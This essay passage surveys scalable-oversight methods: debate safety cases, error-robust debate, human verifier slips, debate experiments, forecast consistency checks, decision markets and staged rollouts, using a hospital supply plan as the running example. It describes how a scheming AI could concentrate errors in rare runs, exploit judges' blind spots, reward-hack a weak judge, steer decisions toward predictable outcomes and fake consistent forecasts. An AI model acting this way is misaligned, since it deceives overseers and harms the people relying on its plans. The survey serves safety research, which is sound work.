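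A scheming AI's errors would not be independent. Over a thousand runs, it could keep its average error rate at 0.1 per cent by behaving perfectly in 999 and badly throughout one. The regular resets make it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs, and continued training corrects the errors that debate exposes. But neither helps much if a single error that the judges can't recognise is enough to cause serious harm.

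Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost and k the number of decisions between rounds of training. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If the training signal is perfect, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an AI that always does what people want, is at most about

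ρk√T

apart from a constant factor. With k = 10 and a million decisions, this comes to 10,000ρ, or 1 per cent of the loss if every decision went as badly as possible. With 100 decisions it comes to 100ρ, which is as bad as the worst case, so the formula guarantees nothing. If the training signal is wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, the limit also includes a term ρε′T, which grows with every decision.

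The hospital makes many low-stakes decisions. If the AI orders too much saline on Monday, someone can correct the order on Tuesday and train the AI not to repeat the mistake. But the old distributor may close its depot after losing the hospital's business, and retraining the AI won't reopen it. Even if the AI is wrong about only one plan in a thousand on average, it may be wrong much more often about plans like this one. The hospital also can't make up for a disaster here with 999 good plans elsewhere.

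In such high-stakes settings, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues have two ideas for extending the argument. One is to generate many candidate actions, so that at least one is likely to be good, and to debate and train on them before the AI carries any out. They think this could repair the third claim but only part of the fourth. Their other idea is to reuse the evidence for the first two claims. For example, a method that finds situations in which the AI would behave badly could both expose exploration hacking and prepare the AI for real use.

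They also suggest that people may be less likely to make a mistake when the consequences are severe. This seems plausible for honest mistakes, since people take more care when a lot is at stake. It is much less reassuring if a dishonest AI is looking for severe errors that people miss, as Robert Moses did when he drafted laws for New York. Buhl and colleagues are far from confident in these ideas and do not think the overall argument is strong with current techniques. They see more immediate promise in using low-stakes systems to do the safety research that high-stakes ones will need.

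### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the safety case, has suggested a way to make debate withstand some systematic errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. If μ is the distribution from which the questions come, the assumption is

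P(a person is wrong about x, when x is drawn from μ) ≤ ε

The opponent may then choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, the opponent can replace the person's answer with any answer it likes. If both AIs have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when it has an argument that survives every such replacement. The questions people actually get wrong are one of the sets the opponent could have chosen, so an argument that survives every replacement also survives people's real mistakes.

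Suppose μ gives equal weight to the hospital plan's 10,000 questions and ε is 1 per cent, so the opponent may overwrite 100 answers. The claim that at least 95 per cent of the 4,000 substitutions are acceptable can still pass if the true figure is 98 per cent, because the opponent would have to change 121 answers to make it fail. The claim that the epilepsy substitute is acceptable fails if it depends on one pharmacist's opinion. The rule therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. It requires the same kind of robustness as spot checks, but here the false answers come from people instead of the AI.

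A list of the overwritten questions could be too long to write out, so Irving uses a saved copy of the opponent instead. Anyone can ask the copy whether it would overwrite a particular answer, and restoring it after each question keeps its replies consistent, as in the protocol of Guan and colleagues. The verifier samples questions from μ to check that the copy does not overwrite too many. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving is unsure how well the method works when the AIs have limited computing power.

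The choice of μ is a bigger problem. It could describe the questions people normally answer, or the questions that trained AIs put to them in debates, and Irving points out that these may be very different. A pharmacist might be right about 99 per cent of the questions in her usual work and make all her mistakes on rare combinations of drugs. If the AIs ask her only about rare combinations, she could be wrong every time. Researchers can record which questions come up in debates, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

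In a comment on the proposal, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. In his analogy, the person is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and μ covers all programs equally. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on any one program, so the opponent can overwrite all of those. The prover then can't win unless it can prove the answer without the oracle.

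The hospital could face the same difficulty. If μ covers every question that pharmacists might answer, questions about one epilepsy drug make up far less than 1 per cent. The opponent could overwrite all of them, and no amount of evidence about the drug would then be enough.

Irving offered two ways to choose ε. Where a larger team with more time and expertise gives more accurate answers, researchers can compare its answers with those of ordinary judges. This requires knowing μ, which he conceded is hard. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the AI stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it a little, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". The first method would miss any mistake that the expert team shares with ordinary judges. The second measures how much error the AI's arguments can tolerate, but people may make more errors than that. Irving also did not address the analogy in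 his reply.

Even a good estimate of ε might not stay accurate. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, noted that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation pushes the mistakes in a particular direction.

### A reviewer who sometimes slips

Mistakes also matter when there is a definite right answer and the person only has to check it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat the person as the verifier and a language model as the prover. In their example, a conference organiser checks an AI's claim that a timetable has no conflicts. She has a complete list of requirements, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions must not overlap. She draws requirements from the list at random and compares the AI's answers with the original records.

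Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim can pass one check if the person makes no mistake, and c the lowest probability that she carries out the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. She rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim.

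Suppose q is 0.5 and c is 0.98, which makes q̄ 0.51. Each pass multiplies the score by about 1.96. With δ at 5 per cent, she needs a score of 20, which takes five passes. A false claim has at most a 51 per cent chance of passing each time, and a failure cuts its score to zero, so on average its score does not grow. It therefore has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, just as a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. This limit holds even if the AI adapts its answers as the review goes on.

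Every extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the AI always answers properly, the probability that a true claim passes all n checks is only guaranteed to be at least cⁿ.

| Checks, all of which must pass | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 67% |

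If a judge carries out each of twenty checks correctly 98 per cent of the time, the judge is guaranteed to accept a true claim only about 67 per cent of the time. If the AI also gives an adequate answer at each check only 99 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 55 per cent.

If her slips are independent, the reviewer can avoid most of this loss by repeating any check that fails and rejecting the claim only if that check fails again. A true claim then passes all 20 checks about 99 per cent of the time, and the chance of accepting a false one rises only to about two in a million. Repeating a check doesn't help if she misunderstands the record the same way both times.

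Splitting up a review can also make each check easier. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a person either multiplies two tables of numbers in full or runs five short random tests that take the same total effort. The person accepts a false result up to 6.2 per cent of the time with the full calculation, and at most 3.3 per cent with the five tests. But these figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is. If the full calculation is half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it meets their targets too.

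The model covers only statements with a definite truth value. The pharmacist could use it to check that the order totals match the demand table, but not that a delay is "harmless", unless the hospital first defines the word. She would also need to know q and c, and c has to hold whatever the AI tells her. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only with a second language model in place of the person, so they did not measure how reliably people carry out such checks.

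### Experiments with human and AI judges

Several experiments from 2026 measured how often judges reach the right verdict after a debate. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One statement in each pair was true. In most of the experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and the judges chose between the statements before and after the debate.

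| Judges | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People, judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Small groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved significantly after a debate, but not after questioning a single AI that defended one of the statements (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). They started below 50 per cent partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Even after the debate, people judging alone did only a little better than guessing. Many of the facts were probably in the AI judges' training data, which left less room for improvement. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no subject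 experts checked their statements.

A debater's style can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one of 68 AI debates about four detective stories. In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30 per cent of the judges could tell which side was being manipulative. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But an AI trained against human judges would also keep the tactics that swayed them.

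Judges in the same experiment were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the side with the true answer always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke second may have been harder.

These error rates show that people can't reliably pick the winner of an ordinary debate, even when the questions have clear answers. They don't estimate Irving's ε, because the judges had to decide the whole dispute, whereas recursive debate asks a person only about one small claim at the end.

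With weaker AI judges, the results of debate seem to depend on whether the critic knows something useful and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested such judges on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two pairings where adding a critic didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

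In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained an AI through debate. A Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions. When the solver trained without a critic, it soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent.

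This is encouraging for the safety case because it shows that debate can make a fallible judge harder to exploit during training. But in early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge tended to reward. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting the critic to 150 words. The limit worked because they had noticed the bias, and they concede that it can also keep a critic from fully explaining a valid objection.

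All of these experiments used questions with known answers. The detective stories name the culprit, the science statements are known to be true or false, and the researchers could check the mathematics, code and puzzles against correct solutions. They needed those answers to measure accuracy, so Wei Dai's objection applies to the experiments too. For questions without known answers, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether people's judgements look reasonable and whether known biases affect them, though this would miss undiscovered biases. The hospital could test its pharmacists on past substitutions with known results, but it would still have to assume that they judge new ones equally well.

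## Facts that lie in the future: forecasts about a plan

A proof depends less on fallible judges if it ends in a measurement. In nuclear disarmament, for example, inspectors need to confirm that an object a country wants to dismantle is a warhead, but the country can't let them see how its warheads are built. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. The country is the prover, and it claims that the object matches a reference warhead.

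Neutrons sent through a warhead produce an image, much as X-rays do. Before the inspection, the country secretly loads detectors with the negative of this image, in the form of visible bubbles. When a matching warhead is in the beam, every detector ends up with about as many bubbles as it would with nothing there. The result is flat apart from random noise, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If the object doesn't match the warhead, the two images don't cancel out.

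A cheating country could load one set of detectors with the negative of a fake, so the inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. With one reference warhead and one tested object, the country has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the assignment it needs. Over five rounds with fresh detectors, its chance of getting that assignment every time is 1 in 32. Like the prover in the sum-check protocol, the country has to commit before the random draw.

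In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. The matching pattern gave a flat result. The detectors clearly detected three of the four altered patterns, but the fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was borderline and needed more measurements.

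The inspector still has to trust the reference warhead. Philippe and colleagues suggest that inspectors could choose one from a weapon in active service. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that every such measurement depends on the reference being authentic. Once the inspector accepts the reference, she can settle the last fact by counting bubbles. But the hospital's pharmacist has to approve or reject the supply plan in September, when she can't yet measure January's deliveries.

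### Checking forecasts against one another

She can compare the AI's forecasts with one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for AI systems whose answers nobody can check directly. If an AI gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it has to give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. Otherwise at least one forecast is wrong, though the check can't show which. When they asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, the total differed from 100 per cent by more than 20 percentage points in 11 per cent of cases.

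Suppose the hospital's AI gives a probability of 0.6 that deliveries will continue all winter and, when asked separately, 0.5 that they will not. Exactly one of these will happen, so the two numbers should add up to 1. If the AI were willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if deliveries continue, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if they do not, someone could sell it both for £1.10 and pay back exactly £1 whatever happened.

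Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this guaranteed profit, called arbitrage, to measure inconsistency. They imagine a market in which prices move as people trade, so the profit is smaller than 10p. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, it is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, the profit is about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but the profit is nearly six times as large.

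If the AI instead answers 0.9 and 0.1, the profit is zero. These forecasts pass the check whether the lorries arrive all winter or stop in the first week of January, and forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would pass too.

Paleka and colleagues tested language models on ten such relations and compared the results with the models' Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A positive correlation in the table means the less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

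| Check | What it requires | Failures by OpenAI's o1-mini | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same forecast for the same question in other words | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
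| All ten together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, while the negation check was useful on one and misleading on the other. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few forecasters, and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When they made a model's forecasts more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

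Newer systems make fewer of these mistakes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that these systems now understand that probabilities add up to 100 per cent but still sometimes misapply probability.

An AI that isn't trying to be accurate can also pass the checks easily. Answering 50 per cent to everything satisfies seven of the ten relations. A dishonest AI could satisfy all ten by setting the chance of a delivery failure at 1 per cent and calculating every other forecast from that false figure, much as the lying prover did in the sum-check example. Fluri and colleagues accept that the checks can prove there is an error but can't rule one out.

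### Forecasts about plans that nobody carries out

The pharmacist most needs the forecast "if the group runs this plan, no ward will run out of a drug it needs". If she rejects the plan, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. An AI could therefore predict disaster for every plan except the one it prefers, and if she rejected the others, she would have no outcomes to check those predictions against.

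Rewarding the AI for accuracy on the chosen plan can make things worse. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which also works for the hospital. Suppose the group has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a shortage if it moves to the new distributor and a 25 per cent chance if it stays with the old one. It follows the AI's forecasts, then pays the AI according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. An honest AI makes the group move and expects a score of

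0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

If the AI falsely says that moving has only a 20 per cent chance of success, the group stays, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56

The AI does better by steering the group to the worse option, because that outcome is easier to predict.

The same difficulty affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Experts bet on the result of each option, the decision-maker picks an option after seeing the prices, and the bets on the others are cancelled. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a payment rule can make an honest forecast strictly better than any other only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts forecast. Otherwise, two experts who disagree only about an option that has no chance of being chosen would have no reason to report different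 forecasts.

If every option does have a chance, a simple rule works. The decision-maker scores the forecast for the chosen option and divides the score by the probability of choosing that option. If option a has probability dₐ and its forecast has expected score sₐ, the expert's expected payment is

Σ dₐ × (sₐ / dₐ) = Σ sₐ

The probabilities cancel out, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice. (This covers one forecast at a time. An expert who bets repeatedly might still mislead the others and profit by correcting them later.)

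The hospital group would have to let chance overrule its judgement. It could follow the forecasts 99 times in 100 and otherwise do the opposite, but it might then have to run a plan that it expected to leave wards without medicine, which no hospital could defend to its patients. Making the unwanted choice rarer raises the payment when it happens. At one chance in a million, a £100 reward becomes £100 million, and the payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

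Hudson avoids the random choice by using two AIs, each of which earns its own accuracy score minus the other's. An AI no longer gains by steering the group to a more predictable option, because that raises both scores equally. In equilibrium, the group picks its preferred option and gets honest forecasts about it. But the main theorem assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities. Nobody knows the true probability of a winter failure, and two similar AIs could make the same mistake. The AIs also have only a weak incentive to be honest about rejected options.

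The group could instead ask one AI for a recommendation and reward it according to how well things turn out. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that this can reveal the best option without the group having to choose at random. But the group would have to put a value on every outcome, including the harm to a patient who misses a dose.

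A long record of decisions doesn't remove the problem either. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a decision-maker and an adviser, one of whom is better informed, and an observer who sees only the results of the decision-maker's choices. If the decision-maker and adviser choose at the same time, a scoring test can eventually identify the better-informed one. But with two options, any such test may lead the decision-maker to choose so badly that people get at most half the achievable benefit, an amount that picking at random would guarantee. The result assumes that both care only about winning the test, which is extreme for a hospital board but less so for an AI trained to pass it.

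Even an accurate conditional forecast may not measure the effect of a decision. Suppose there is an even chance that the new distributor's finances are sound. If they are, the plan has a 95 per cent chance of success, and otherwise 60 per cent. The board will see the accounts before it votes and will approve the plan only if the finances are sound. The correct forecast for "if the board approves the plan" is therefore 95 per cent, but if the group ran the plan without seeing the accounts, the chance of success would be 77.5 per cent. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* raises this objection to decision markets in general, arguing that their prices show what to expect after observing a decision, which may differ from what the decision causes. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on a random decision avoid the problem, but this requires the random choice that the hospital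 couldn't defend.

### Markets that pay out without an answer

All of these methods eventually need an outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays forecasters without one. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. It then uses the last forecast in place of the outcome and pays earlier forecasters according to how much closer they moved the market to that forecast. The final few get a flat fee instead.

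If the last forecast is r, someone who moved the market from p to q earns

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the market gives the winter deliveries a 50 per cent chance and the last forecast will be 70 per cent. Moving the market to 70 per cent earns 0.082, moving it to 80 per cent earns 0.054, and leaving it unchanged earns nothing. A forecaster therefore does best by predicting the last forecast. If enough others with new information make forecasts in between, she can do little to influence the last one, so an honest forecaster's best guess about it is very close to her own opinion.

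Honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. This result depends on five assumptions:

- Everyone is perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, and everyone knows this.
- They all start from the same prior probabilities.
- Each different piece of private information leads to a different forecast.
- Once the true answer is given, one forecaster's information reveals nothing about another's.
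- Everyone's information is worth at least some minimum amount, and no single piece is decisive.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets cannot be truthful without the second assumption. The fourth assumption would be the hardest for the hospital to meet. Ten copies of one AI would share many mistakes, so the last copy's forecast could confirm the others' error. Ten different AIs would have a similar problem if they had all read the same misleading report about the distributor.

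The market has other equilibria. Everyone could repeat the same forecast, though they would earn nothing, or everyone could swap "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues consider these less plausible and call for experiments, which they had not run. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives a more sceptical assessment. It discusses a market on whether scientific results would replicate. The organisers settled this market at the final prices because the replications took too long. The traders had expected a normal payout when forecasting, so the market provides no evidence that they would have been honest without one.

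### How accurate AI forecasters are

By late 2026, AI systems were about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question in a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The difference was far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had lost by 20 points. The choice of AI systems matters, since a team of all 274 systems in the summer tournament lost by 12 points.

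In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. All of the contest's questions were resolved within the season. January's deliveries are four months away in September, so the result is useful evidence of how well an AI can forecast that far ahead. It is much weaker evidence of how well an AI can predict one distributor's treatment of one customer, which depends on private facts that aren't in the news.

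The plan also needs conditional forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists these first among the remaining challenges and writes that researchers still need to learn how AI's success declines on less traditional questions.

There is less evidence about longer periods. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that the best human forecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Forecasting skill therefore seems to hold up over most of a year, but this doesn't show that it holds up over a decade, when the political and economic conditions behind a forecast may have changed completely. To prepare a longer test, Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will have answers by 2028. The checks can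 reveal contradictions before then, but nobody can calculate the forecasts' accuracy until the answers are known.

Developers can also test an AI on past events by giving it only the information available beforehand and asking it to predict the outcome. The hospital could do this with the last ten winters. Paleka and colleagues warn that such tests are unreliable when nobody knows exactly what an AI's training data contained, because the data may include the outcome. Ten winters would also give only ten results, none from a year in which the distributor supplied the whole group.

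An AI with an excellent record can still lie about one plan, and the outcome may not expose the lie. If the AI gives the deliveries a 90 per cent chance of success and they fail, it can say that this was the one time in ten. If the true chance was 70 per cent, failure was only three times as likely as the AI claimed, so one winter's failure is weak evidence that it lied.

An honest forecast doesn't settle the leaf fact either. If the AI forecasts 90 per cent and is perfectly calibrated, so events it gives a 90 per cent chance happen nine times in ten, the pharmacist still has to decide whether a one-in-ten risk to the wards is acceptable.

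### Running the plan in stages

The group can rely less on forecasts by carrying out the plan in stages and measuring the results of each stage before approving the next. In September, "the first wards to move will get their drugs on time" is a forecast, but by November the pharmacist can check it against the delivery records. She needs to trust the AI only about the next stage, and if it is wrong, the mistake affects only a few wards.

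Approving a plan in stages also helps with decisions nobody can make in advance. *Using Betting Markets to Make Decisions* gives the example of a city that hits a water main while digging a subway line and has to choose between moving the main and moving the line. The hospital will run into problems like this too, and if all 10,000 steps of its plan were approved at once, the planner would have to anticipate every problem.

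A random choice is hard to defend for the whole plan, but it is reasonable if the group has, say, 40 similar wards and nobody knows which distributor would serve them better. The group could draw lots to pick 20 wards to move in October. Every ward then has an even chance of either option, so the condition in Chen, Kash and colleagues' theorem holds for each ward. The group can score forecasts for both distributors, and their rule only doubles the payments. The draw also removes the confusion between conditional and causal forecasts, because what the board knows about the distributor doesn't affect which wards move.

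The measurements still cover only what has happened so far. A warehouse that serves 20 wards well may fail when all 40 depend on it, and good deliveries in October don't show how the distributor will ration drugs in a January shortage. A dishonest AI also has a reason to make the early stages go well if they lead to a stage that nobody can undo.

Some steps are irreversible from the start. If a patient has a first seizure in years after changing to the substitute drug, switching back doesn't undo the harm. Other steps become irreversible gradually. The old distributor might keep its depot open after losing five wards but close it after losing 20, and the group may not learn the limit until it has passed it. Once the depot closes, the pharmacist can still measure a failure but can't reverse the move.

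She can test part of the return to the old distributor in advance. If the group switches one ward back for a week, it will learn how long the switch takes and whether the ward gets its drugs. This is better evidence than a promise in a contract, though it doesn't show that 40 wards could switch back at once during a shortage.

The group could also put the irreversible steps last. If it pays the old distributor to keep the depot open until April, it can compare the two suppliers over the winter before it ends the old contract. It would pay for two suppliers for several months, and the old one might still go out of business. Patients who need the epilepsy drug could stay on the old product until then, but the delay doesn't remove the risk for anyone who changes earlier.
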